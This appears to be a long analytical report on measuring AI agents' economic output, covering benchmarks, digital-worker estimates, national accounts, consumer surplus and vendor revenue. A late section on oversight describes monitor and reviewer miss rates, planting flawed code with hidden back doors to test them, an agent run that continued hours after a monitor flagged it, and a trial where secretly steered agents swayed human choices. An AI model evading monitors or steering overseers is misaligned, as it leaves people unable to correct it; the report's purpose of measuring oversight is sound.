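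The 1.64 hours is too high an estimate of *E*, because Zeinali and colleagues subtract the AI's running time from the expert's time but not the time a person spends checking the work. An employer has no expert version to compare the work with and must read it to judge its quality. If that takes 30 minutes per task, the saving falls to 1.14 hours. They also count a failed task as saving zero hours, although someone has to discover the failure before redoing the work.

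The choice of expert matters even more. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI, those experts took about 23 percent less time than experts without it, and the model matched their work only about half as often. The net value fell by 70 percent and the time saved by 65 percent, which works out at about $22 and 35 minutes per task. Both comparisons are valid, but the experts with AI are closer to the people an employer would now hire, and the value of replacing them will keep falling as their tools improve.

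GDPval measures what models can do on a chosen set of tasks, and that choice is disputable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, since AI's effects are very uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a reasonable way to track the most advanced models. Neither benchmark gives a total for agents' work, because that would require weighting tasks according to the jobs people actually give to agents.

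The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 freelance projects with real prices in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators decided whether a paying client would accept the AI's version, and the best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Agents are now much more capable, so this figure is out of date. But it was far below the GDPval scores of models at the time, partly because the freelance projects were longer and a client needs every part of the delivery to work.

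Epoch AI's test of models on its own work, which no model has passed, also shows that a high score doesn't guarantee usable work. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from graphics to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026). But *a* in the formula is the share of jobs that people accept, and work that meets two thirds of the criteria may need a complete redo. If a task takes an employee ten hours and Epoch AI would reject the model's result, the model should be credited with zero hours, not 6.5.

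### Counting digital workers

Epoch AI also estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could then do. It first estimated that GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, using the number of OpenAI's chips and the number of ChatGPT messages. It then divided that total by the number of tokens that correspond to a person's working day.

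| What a working day corresponds to | Number of digital workers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from a person's thinking speed of 380 words a minute | 80 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens, from what GPT-5 used on METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |

The estimate of 7 million workers is a compromise between these, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI also tried earlier researchers' method, which divides the hardware's speed by an estimate of the human brain's, and got only about 100,000 workers.

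The result is so uncertain because there is no established rate for converting tokens into hours. In the billing repair, the agent wrote about 18,000 tokens to do a three-hour job, which would be 49,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing Epoch AI's total of 19 trillion generated tokens by that gives about 390 million workers. Only the tokens the agent wrote are comparable with that total, so an analyst who mistakenly used all 4 million tokens from the job, including the history the agent kept re-reading, would get 1.8 million workers, more than 200 times fewer.

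Epoch AI's newer estimate starts from hardware instead of tokens per job. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many chips manufacturers could make from the memory that will ship between 2025 and 2027, and how many agents each chip could run at once. The hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Li and Bye calculate that these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The number of employees is about four times the number of agents only because a machine can run for 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40.

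That comparison treats an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of a person's work. If an agent finishes a three-hour repair in 25 minutes, the comparison understates its output about sevenfold. If the company then throws the repair away, the comparison still counts 25 minutes of work, even though the company got nothing from it. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

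Counts of digital workers describe how much agents could do if they all had suitable work. Li and Bye doubt that demand will keep up with this capacity. If only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue is on course to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

### The literature review that fell from $2,000 to $2

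Every estimate in hours or wages assumes that the time or pay a person would need to do a job is a fair measure of the job's size. This assumption holds when an agent replaces a person, but not when it does work that no one did before, such as rechecking 20,000 invoices every night.

*AI Dark Output*, by the AI industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a literature review whose price falls from $2,000 to $2. People then order one before every project, rather than ordering the same number and keeping the savings. SemiAnalysis sees anecdotal signs that much current spending on tokens buys work that people wouldn't have ordered at the old price, but the tokens don't show how much. Some agent work clearly replaces work done by people. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once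 handed to a coworker or contractor. The survey didn't measure what share of AI's total work this made up.

Suppose an organisation bought 100 reviews a year at $2,000 each and now buys 10,000 at $2 each. If a researcher earns $80 an hour, each old review took 25 hours, so the new reviews are equivalent to 250,000 hours of human work, or about 125 people working full-time for a year. The organisation never had more than the equivalent of one or two people working on reviews, and it would not have hired 125.

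The extra 9,900 reviews are worth at least $2 but less than $2,000 each, because buyers ordered them at the lower price and not at the higher one. Together they are worth between $19,800 and $19.8 million. Narrowing that range requires knowing how many reviews people would have bought at prices in between. If demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, the extra reviews are worth about $9.9 million. If a 1% price cut always raises orders by the same percentage, they are worth $360,000, or about $36 each. Both curves pass through the two observed points, so the data don't favour either.

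### Which year's prices to use

Anyone who adds literature reviews to other work has to choose a weight for them. Suppose agents also handle support calls, whose price and number don't change.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews | 100 at $2,000 | 10,000 at $2 |
| Support calls | 10,000 at $5 | 10,000 at $5 |

Spending falls from $250,000 to $70,000. To find the change in volume, a statistician values both years' quantities at the same prices. At year-one prices, the work of year two is worth $20.05 million against $250,000, so volume has grown 80-fold. At year-two prices, it is worth $70,000 against $50,200, so volume has grown 1.4-fold. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

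√(80.2 × 1.394) ≈ 10.6

All three results are arithmetically correct. At year-one prices, all 10,000 reviews count at $2,000 each, the price buyers paid when they bought only 100, so reviews get nearly all the weight. At year-two prices, even the original 100 count at only $2 each, so reviews get little weight. The Fisher index uses no information about what the extra reviews were worth to their buyers. If we add that worth to year-one spending, output has grown about 2.4-fold with the lower of the two demand estimates and 41-fold with the higher.

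Measuring in hours still means choosing weights, because the hours a person would have needed are year-one weights. If a review took 25 hours and a call takes 15 minutes, the agents' human-time equivalent rises from 5,000 to 252,500 hours, or about 50-fold. Human-time equivalents will therefore tend to overstate growth most for the work that agents have made cheapest, where the number of jobs also grows fastest.

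Statisticians could reduce the problem by measuring often while prices are falling, because the number of reviews that people order at $500 and at $50 helps to show what the extra ones are worth. They could also report replaced work and new work separately. In the example, valuing the original 100 reviews at the old price and the other 9,900 at $2 gives growth of only 8 percent, which is a lower bound on total growth. Employment forecasters need only the replaced work, since agents could have displaced at most 2,500 hours of researchers' time. People who oversee agents need the count of all 10,000 reviews, because any of them could contain an error that somebody relies on.

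### How to inflate the hours

The easiest way to inflate a human-time equivalent is to choose a high estimate of how long a person would have taken, which a company can do without lying. METR's contractors have little background on a task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and METR believes that they take longer than people who know the project. An engineer who knows the billing software might need one hour for the repair, while a contractor might need three. After subtracting the maintainer's half-hour review, the agent has saved 30 minutes by the first estimate and 2.5 hours by the second. A threefold difference in the baseline becomes a fivefold difference in the time saved, because the review takes the same time in both cases.

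Leaving out the time that people spend on direction and review has a similar effect, and organisations can do it without noticing. If the engineer's department reports the hours saved and the maintainer belongs to another department, the maintainer's half hour isn't counted. The formula also gives companies a reason to skip the review, because doing so raises *E* from 2.5 hours to 3 and helps managers meet targets for hours saved. An overseer should therefore ask for accepted hours and review hours separately, and treat a fall in review hours as a warning until the company can show that errors haven't risen.

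A vendor can also use its own model to judge how long the work would have taken a person and whether it succeeded, as Anthropic does with Claude. The vendor benefits if the model overestimates either the time or the success rate. Using another company's model removes this conflict of interest, but its judgments can still be wrong. *Joules-to-GDP* used a Google model to judge a Chinese model's work, and the Google model's judgments matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be between about 55 and 84 percent.

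The most reliable check is to time people on the same jobs. Each quarter, a company could pick 30 of its agents' accepted repairs at random and have engineers who know the software, but haven't seen the agent's version, redo them by hand. For three-hour jobs, this would take 90 hours and cost $7,200. The company could then correct the quarter's total by the ratio of measured to estimated times. This method doesn't work for the 9,900 extra literature reviews, because having a researcher spend 25 hours redoing one would only confirm the old cost, which nobody was willing to pay.

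## Where agent work appears and disappears in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces for final use, is based mostly on prices that buyers paid, whereas an estimate based on human hours gives agent work a price that nobody has to pay. Agent work enters GDP under the same rules as electricity or legal advice, and those rules make it hard to identify. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* notes that the US national accounts have no line item for AI.

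AI is hard to find in the national accounts partly because of their product categories. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the tables tracing what American industries buy and sell distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but have only one category for engineering services. AI has no category of its own, so statisticians have to look for it inside software, data processing and research.

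### What the accounts record when a company buys agent work

Statisticians avoid counting production twice by adding up each firm's value added, which is its output minus its intermediate inputs, the things it buys and uses up in production. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software design company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells custom software for $100. The AI vendor adds $25 of value and the design company adds $75. GDP rises by $100, the price of the software, which already includes the $25.

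The code generator may have saved the design company far more than $25. Highfill and colleagues expect such gains to end up in the company's profits, where statisticians can't separate them from the effects of good management or a customer who pays generously.

The billing repair shows up even less in GDP. The company pays its vendor $6 for the successful run and $13.50 for the failed one, and the accounts don't separate the useful spending from the wasted spending. The vendor's value added rises by $19.50, the company's falls by $19.50, and GDP stays the same. The repair raises GDP only if customers respond to correct bills by buying more or paying more, or if the price index treats a more reliable service as a cheaper one.

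Agent work counts directly as final output when it creates a lasting asset. If a telephone company's staff write a customer-service program for the company's own use, statisticians record the program as investment, even though nobody buys it. They usually value such software at what it cost to produce, so measured investment falls if agents write the program more cheaply.

### When a subscription becomes an investment

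Countries compile their national accounts under a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest edition in June 2025 through its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). As Strassner explains in *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, the revision gives AI an "of which" line under computer software, so countries can show how much of their software investment is AI. The line is part of the existing software total, so it adds nothing to GDP. It covers AI systems that firms own, but not the agent work they buy by the token.

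How GDP treats purchased work depends on the contract. According to the UN's *Digitalisation*, a consultation draft of the relevant SNA chapter, firms mainly use cloud services as intermediate inputs. But a software licence that runs for more than a year counts as the user's asset, and a one-year licence that renews automatically is treated the same way for practical reasons. A company that has a long contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk is treated as the server's owner.

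Suppose a company spends $24,000 on agents over two years. The effect on GDP can depend on how it pays, even if the agents do the same work. If it pays by use, the spending counts as an intermediate input in the national accounts, and GDP doesn't change unless the company's own sales do. If it buys a two-year licence for the same agents from a vendor in the same country, the $24,000 counts as investment, which adds to GDP.

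Bontadini and colleagues argue that the revision therefore misses the most common way of buying AI, paying by use without a long contract. They treat part of this spending as rent for equipment and models that the vendor owns. Recording it as an ordinary input makes AI-using industries look less capital-intensive than they are and vendors look more so, but the two errors roughly cancel in the national total. The total is too low when a company uses paid tokens to build something lasting, such as a customised model, and the accounts don't count the cost as investment. The vendor's invoice doesn't show whether the agent fixed a bug or built a new billing system.

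Cloud services that cross borders are also hard to track. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* gives the example of users in one country who pay 100 to a provider's headquarters in a second country, which passes 60 to its data centre in a third. Ideally, statisticians would record an import of 100 from the country with the data centre. But jobs move between data centres, and even the provider can't easily tell where one ran. The guidance's preferred method, in the version issued for consultation, is therefore to record the actual payments. As a result, national figures for AI services will partly depend on which countries vendors invoice from.

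### A $10,000 service and a 50-cent will

SemiAnalysis uses the term "dark output" for economic value from AI that official statistics miss or badly distort. Three of its examples show how much the effect of AI work on GDP depends on who buys it and at what price.

| What changes | Paid before | Paid after | Immediate change in GDP at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI firm supplies a company's personnel service | $10,000 | $10,000 | None |
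| The company does the same service itself with tokens | $10,000 | $10 | None, if its sales don't change |
| A household gets its will from an AI service | $150 | $0.50 | −$149.50 |

In the first case, the old provider might have spent $8,000 on staff and kept $2,000. The AI firm spends $10 on tokens and keeps $9,990. Value added is $10,000 either way, so GDP is the same, but $8,000 of wages has become profit. SemiAnalysis expects this outcome only where sellers have enough market power to keep their prices up.

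In the second case, SemiAnalysis calculates that GDP falls by $9,990. This is wrong for an ordinary company, because the personnel service was an intermediate input. Suppose the company sells $100,000 of goods to households. Before the change, it added $90,000 of value and the provider added $10,000. Afterwards, the company adds $99,990 and the token vendor adds $10, so GDP is still $100,000. Gross output, the sum of all firms' sales, does fall by $9,990, because it counts the personnel service once by itself and again in the price of the goods.

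The SemiAnalysis figure would be right if the buyer were a household or a government office whose output statisticians value at cost, or if the service were custom software, which counts as investment. Most company purchases of agent work fit none of these cases, so doing a service in-house typically moves value added from one industry to another. Statistics for the personnel industry would show a decline, and the company would appear more productive.

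The will is different because a household buys it for its own use. Suppose 1,000 households make the switch and their spending on wills falls from $150,000 to $500. If the price index follows the price of a will, it falls by 99.7 percent, and real output is still 1,000 wills, worth $150,000 at the old price. But statisticians price legal services largely by surveying lawyers' charges, which may even rise if lawyers are left with only the complicated wills. If the index misses the cheaper wills, real output appears to fall by $149,500.

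Statistical agencies have been slow to include cheaper substitutes before. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that the US consumer price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones.

### Testing the dark output argument

Households can spend the $149,500 they save on wills on something else, such as restaurant meals. Total spending is then $150,000 again, and real output at the old prices is $299,500 ($150,000 of wills and $149,500 of meals). If the price index misses the fall in the price of wills, the accounts show real output of $150,000, the same as before. This error hides the gain, but it doesn't produce the fall in GDP that SemiAnalysis warns about.

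This adjustment takes time and depends on the lawyers finding other paid work. Until they do, they have less to spend, so GDP can fall for reasons unrelated to measurement. Coyle and Poquiz expect something like this in the short run, with measured output falling while people are better off, but they think wider effects may eventually raise total output.

If a household writes its will with a free chatbot, GDP omits the work even with a perfect price index, because the national accounts exclude most services that people perform for themselves. In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid proposed treating unpaid work as production if the household could have paid someone else to do it. By that test, writing the will is production, as are home cooking and childcare. SemiAnalysis cites an official British estimate that household production is worth 63.1 percent of GDP, so the exclusion was very large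 before AI arrived.

SemiAnalysis expects new work, such as preparing a file on the other person before every meeting, to become the larger part of dark output. But a file that a company prepares for its own meeting is an intermediate input, which GDP is not supposed to count separately. If the file helps the company win a better contract, its value appears in the company's sales. If it changes nothing, the cost of the tokens fairly measures what the economy gained, or perhaps overstates it. Adding an estimated value for these files to GDP would count the successful ones twice.

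The headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly help with or take over. SemiAnalysis says that it doesn't measure missing output. The firm ranks its evidence from benchmark results at the lowest level, through companies' reports of AI in everyday use, to insurers accepting the risk of AI errors at the highest. It had found no evidence at the top two levels, and most of what it did find pointed to AI helping workers instead of replacing them.

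Its main sign of dark output in the official data is falling employment in exposed occupations alongside rising average wages. Average wages could rise without anyone getting a raise. If a firm has five juniors on $60,000 and five seniors on $150,000, the average is $105,000. If three juniors leave, the average rises to about $124,000. The pattern is consistent with AI doing the juniors' work, but a hiring freeze in a weak market would produce it too.

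The in-house case can be tested more directly, since companies that replace outside services with tokens should buy fewer inputs for the same output. In the baseline model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, AI saves inputs and raises productivity. The results were less robust when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

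Economists who looked for unmeasured digital output after the productivity slowdown of the 2000s found some, but too little to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and don't think AI changes the headline figures much today. If all the quality improvement they estimate for AI had passed into final products, real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which they call an upper bound. The gap for chips is better documented. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that US growth figures are about 0.3 points too low because they leave out the value that American firms create by designing chips that are made and sold abroad.

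The dark output argument still holds for the price indices of services that households buy, such as legal advice and medical care, which are seriously flawed. These flaws existed before AI, and faster price falls will make them worse.

### AI as an island

For their AI GDP account, Korinek and McKelvey imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy and exports AI services to it. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Training a model counts as investment because the model helps to produce later services. Chips come from the human economy, so buying and installing them adds equal amounts to imports and investment, which cancel out.

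Their estimate for the United States in 2025 is:

| Component | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

This is about as much as the revenue of the US passenger airlines. The island account brings together activity that the official accounts scatter across many industries, which an AI line under software would not do. It also includes the computing behind free chatbots, for which no sales figures exist. Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey argue that governments will need such a series if AI starts to replace labour, because income and payroll taxes depend on wages. They think past technologies caused only modest measurement errors because the benefits had to pass through human workers and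 consumers, and that AI could remove this limit.

The main objection is that the account measures computation regardless of what it achieves. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the $164.4 billion of AI services rather than observing it. They take their estimate of spending on the computing that runs models for users and multiply it by 1.5 to allow for the vendors' margin. They also set service labour at 10 percent of the same spending. Because these ratios are fixed, AI GDP at current prices was between 1.13 and 1.15 times their estimate of computing spending in every year from 2023 to 2025. The billing company's failed run would add more than twice as much to AI GDP as the successful one.

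The estimate of AI services is also hard to reconcile with sales. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and cloud services at $72 billion in 2025, less than half of the $164.4 billion that Korinek and McKelvey impute to the United States alone. Free use and the AI that companies run inside their own products, such as search engines, must both account for some of the difference. The rest may come from the assumed margin or the assumption that half of all computing goes to serving users.

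The inflation-adjusted version is further from what people could have experienced. Real AI GDP grew by 2,658 percent in 2025, to $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, which is more than the American economy produced in 2023. The figure is this high because each unit of AI capability is valued at what it cost in 2023, when people bought far less of it. Korinek and McKelvey say that their series tracks productive capacity, which may not bring matching benefits for people, and they consider conventional GDP the better guide to human welfare so far.

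### What users would give up

Surveys can approach the benefit directly. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *β* log *p*))

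Here *p* is the amount offered. The median valuation is e^(−*α*/*β*), the amount that half of people would accept. The mean is the area under the curve that plots the share of people who refuse each amount, from zero to $500.

Consumer surplus is the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 the estimated mean per user was $124.50 a month and the median about $11. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025. GDP leaves out nearly all of this value. According to Coyle and Poquiz, only about one in 26 of ChatGPT's weekly users had a standard paid subscription in May 2025.

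The gap between the mean and the median shows that the total depends on a minority of enthusiasts. About 12 percent of users refused even $500, but the calculation treats them as if they would have accepted it. If one user in ten would refuse $1,000, raising the limit to that amount would add at least $50 to the mean, or 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that answers to hypothetical offers may differ from real choices, but they expect this bias to be similar in each round, which would make the trend more reliable than the level.

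They conclude that users receive far more value than vendors earn, and compare the $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion. The revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 that the research firm Gartner published that July, so the twelvefold ratio is rough. The conclusion probably still holds, because an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the surplus at $97 billion in 2024 and the main vendors' US revenue at about $7 billion.

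Nguyen, one of the researchers, updates the figures on a web page also called *What is generative AI worth?*. The surplus reached $183 billion in July 2026, 58 percent more than a year before. But the average valuation fell slightly between March and July, and new users accounted for the growth. These figures are a useful check on the island account. If people's benefits had grown in step with real AI GDP, which rose more than 27-fold in a year, a typical user's valuation would surely have risen a lot.

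The surveys miss important agent work, such as repairing a company's software or answering its customers, because they cover only tools that individuals use themselves. Adding the whole $172 billion to GDP could also count part of the benefit twice. Almost half of the users in the March survey used AI for their jobs, and some may have valued it because it helps them earn more, which the accounts already record as income.

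### What vendor revenue measures

Revenue is the most direct evidence of agent work in the national accounts. Unlike token counts or computing power, it shows that customers expected the work to be worth at least its price. But what customers pay can change while the work stays the same.

Adding up the revenue of different AI companies counts the same money several times. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding agent. The agent's developer pays $70 of that to a model vendor, which pays $40 to a cloud company. The three companies report $210 of revenue, but their value added is $30, $30 and $40, which adds up to the $100 the customer spent. In November 2025 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Part of that money went to model vendors such as Anthropic, which also reported it as revenue. Bontadini and colleagues took care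 not to place the same product in two layers of the industry, but their $72 billion still appears to include payments between layers.

Gross booking causes a similar problem within a single company. If a vendor sells $100 of agent use through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, the vendor may report revenue of $100 and a selling cost of $20 (gross), or revenue of $80 (net). Accounting rules base the choice on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. Of two vendors with the same sales and the same income, one can therefore report 25 percent more revenue than the other.

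Many AI companies publish an annualised run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a vendor earns $1 billion in January and grows by 10 percent a month, it earns $21.4 billion over the year, but its run rate in December is $34.2 billion. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company expected to end the year with a run rate above $20 billion. Press reports later put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. Both figures can be correct, but only the second can be compared with a year of GDP. Run rates are also less reliable when vendors bill by use. If a customer spends one month having agents rewrite an old program, that month's run rate counts the job twelve times. A company can also change what the figure includes, as Salesforce did for its agents.

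Subsidised prices, by contrast, make revenue understate the work. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. If the vendor bought $260 of computing a month to serve such a customer, the accounts would record its value added as minus $60, however useful the work was. If it later raised the price to $300, its revenue from that customer would grow by half with no extra work.

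AI companies are among each other's largest customers. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Some of the investors' money can therefore return to them as revenue. The computing is real, but the sales are weak evidence of demand from customers outside the group. National accountants don't count share purchases as production, but they do count research as investment. If Anthropic uses the computing to develop models, the spending can raise GDP before any outside customer has paid for a task.

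### The Brookings blueprint

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes to fill these gaps in two stages. The quicker one is a Generative AI Intensity Index. Vendors already meter their customers' use, so they would report anonymized totals by industry and region. Statisticians would convert the use of different models into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent, and combine the result with surveys. If the index jumped in legal services, for instance, officials could prepare retraining for legal staff before employment figures changed.

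The blueprint doesn't set the conversion rates, which would largely determine the result. Rates based on price would make the index behave like revenue, and rates based on computing would bring it close to the island account. Leaving tokens unconverted would keep all the faults of token counts. Brookings suggests that the index could help economists tell whether a rise in productivity comes from technology or from firms cutting staff in a weak market. That would require the index to change because the amount of work changed, not because of a switch between models.

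The slower stage would change the accounts themselves. Brookings wants separate categories for investment in AI and for AI services that firms use as inputs, including an estimated value for services that a firm provides to itself. The present tables can't show which industries buy agent work, but the new categories would. The blueprint also proposes recording costs that GDP omits, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks and the loss of value to writers and artists whose work was used to train the models. Most proposals for counting AI cover only missing benefits, and adding those without the costs would bias the accounts upwards.

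Such work usually begins in a satellite account, a supplement that rearranges official data around a theme without changing GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis already has one for the digital economy. It initially overestimated the output of cloud services because the census categories it relied on included unrelated internet and data products, and in 2022 it switched to figures from a private research firm. In a June 2026 blog post, the bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They are meant to cover the production of AI, including building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy. Arora treats the use of AI, and its effects on workers and productivity, as separate problems that the statistical agencies are still working on.

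## Collecting the figures for oversight and for forecasting

National accounts measure agent work by what customers pay for it, but overseers and forecasters need other figures more. Nobody yet publishes those figures for a whole economy, though vendors and auditors could produce them largely from existing records.

### What overseers need

The basic figures for oversight are the share of agent actions that no human checked and the error rate among those actions. Overseers need to break both down by field and by whether the action can be undone.

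| Kind of action | Actions | No human check | Errors among unchecked actions | Unchecked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, reversible | 9,000,000 | 60 percent | 1 percent | 54,000 |
| Software, irreversible | 50,000 | 10 percent | 2 percent | 100 |
| Health care, reversible | 900,000 | 30 percent | 1 percent | 2,700 |
| Health care, irreversible | 50,000 | 40 percent | 2 percent | 400 |

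Overall, 57 percent of the actions had no check, and about 1 percent of those were wrong. The most serious problem, which these totals do not show, is that health care has four times as many irreversible unchecked errors as software, although software has more than nine times as many actions. The closest published figure, Anthropic's upper bound of 73 percent of tool calls with human involvement, does not include error rates.

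A simple random sample would include too few actions from the rows that matter most. Unchecked irreversible actions in health care make up 0.2 percent of the total, so a random sample of 400 actions would include about one. Auditors therefore have to sample each row separately.

They also need to define strictly what counts as a check, because people often approve whatever an agent proposes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which researchers secretly told agents which option to favour. The participants chose that option 86 percent of the time.

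Pistillo and colleagues propose that a company test its oversight by inserting deliberately flawed work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how much of it gets past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors flag 150 of 200 flawed changes and the reviewers catch another 10, 40 get through and the miss rate is 20 percent. American airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images for the same purpose, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the assessors already know. Companies have tested their monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. The true miss rate is probably higher than the measured rate, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

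The time it takes to stop a bad action matters too. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reviewers can also fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 human reviews a week. Anthropic could presumably review faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster.

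### What forecasters need

Forecasters need a fixed panel, which is a set of tasks that testers rerun on a schedule with the same time limit, budget per task, number of attempts and definition of success. Testers should run each new model both with an unchanged harness (the software around the model) and with the best one available. Results with the unchanged harness show how much the model has improved, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much the better harness adds.

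Reusing tasks makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an agent solves 85 of 170 tasks in January and its successor solves 95 in April. If the testers had drawn new tasks for April, the 6-point rise could easily be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. With the same tasks, they might see that the new agent solved 14 tasks that the old one failed and failed 4 that the old one solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 30.

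A panel stops being useful when agents solve nearly everything in it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. A panel therefore needs some tasks far beyond current agents, and its managers have to keep adding harder ones. METR's first time-horizon study had the opposite problem with models from before 2023, which could do very little. To include them, it added a set of very short software tasks to its panel of 170.

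When a definition has to change, statisticians can run the old and new versions side by side once and mark the break in the series. When the Census Bureau widened its question on AI use, the share of firms reporting it rose from 10 to 17 percent, and by February 2026 it was 18 percent. Dividing 18 by 1.7, the ratio between the two answers, gives about 10.6 percent on the old basis, so AI use had grown by around 6 percent, not the 80 percent that comparing 10 with 18 would give. This assumes that the ratio stays the same, which becomes less certain the longer the series runs.

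A task panel shows only what agents can do. To project how much work they will do, forecasters also need a customer panel, in which the same few thousand firms report their agent use every quarter and new firms are added as a separate group.

### Auditing a million completions

Overseers and forecasters can both use a vendor's count of accepted completions if someone independent checks it. The audit has five steps:

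1. A standards body publishes a definition of a completion, including who has to accept the work and how long the reversal window lasts. Brookings suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the work on standards for usage metrics.
2. The vendor logs every completion under that definition, with a job number, the field, the kind of check and whether the result can be undone. It gives the auditor the full list of job numbers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, so that it can't tidy up the sample afterwards.
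3. An outside body draws jobs at random from the list.
4. Reviewers who know the field examine each job and decide whether a competent customer would have accepted it.
5. The auditor multiplies the vendor's total by the share that the reviewers accepted.

Suppose the vendor reports 1,000,000 completions and reviewers accept 240 of 400, or 60 percent. The estimate is 600,000. Its 95 percent margin of error is

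1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points, which is 48,000 completions. The true number is therefore probably between 552,000 and 648,000. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews, 1,600. Because the number of reviews doesn't depend on the vendor's total, an audit costs a large vendor much less per job than a small one.

The margin covers only the luck of the draw, and reviewers make mistakes as well. The formula for errors in Claude's labels of tool calls applies to them too. Solved for the true share of sound work, it gives

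*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *r*, *s* and *f* are the shares they accept of all work, of sound work and of faulty work. With *s* at 95 percent and *f* at 10 percent, the 60 percent becomes 59 percent, which hardly matters. With strict reviewers who accept only 80 percent of sound work, it becomes 71 percent, and the estimate rises to 714,000. Planted jobs can measure both rates, since the auditor knows which of them are sound.

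A sample drawn from the vendor's list can't include jobs the vendor left off, so auditors have to look for them in customers' records. If auditors pick 200 agent jobs from those records and find 180 on the vendor's list, the list covers about 90 percent of the work, and the estimate rises from 600,000 to about 667,000. Census officials use a similar method to estimate how many people a census missed.

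Random audits often miss rare, serious harm. If reviewers examine 400 jobs and find no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, or 7,500 jobs in a million. Overseers therefore need incident reports and targeted checks of risky actions as well as the random sample.

### Privacy, trade secrets and shared agents

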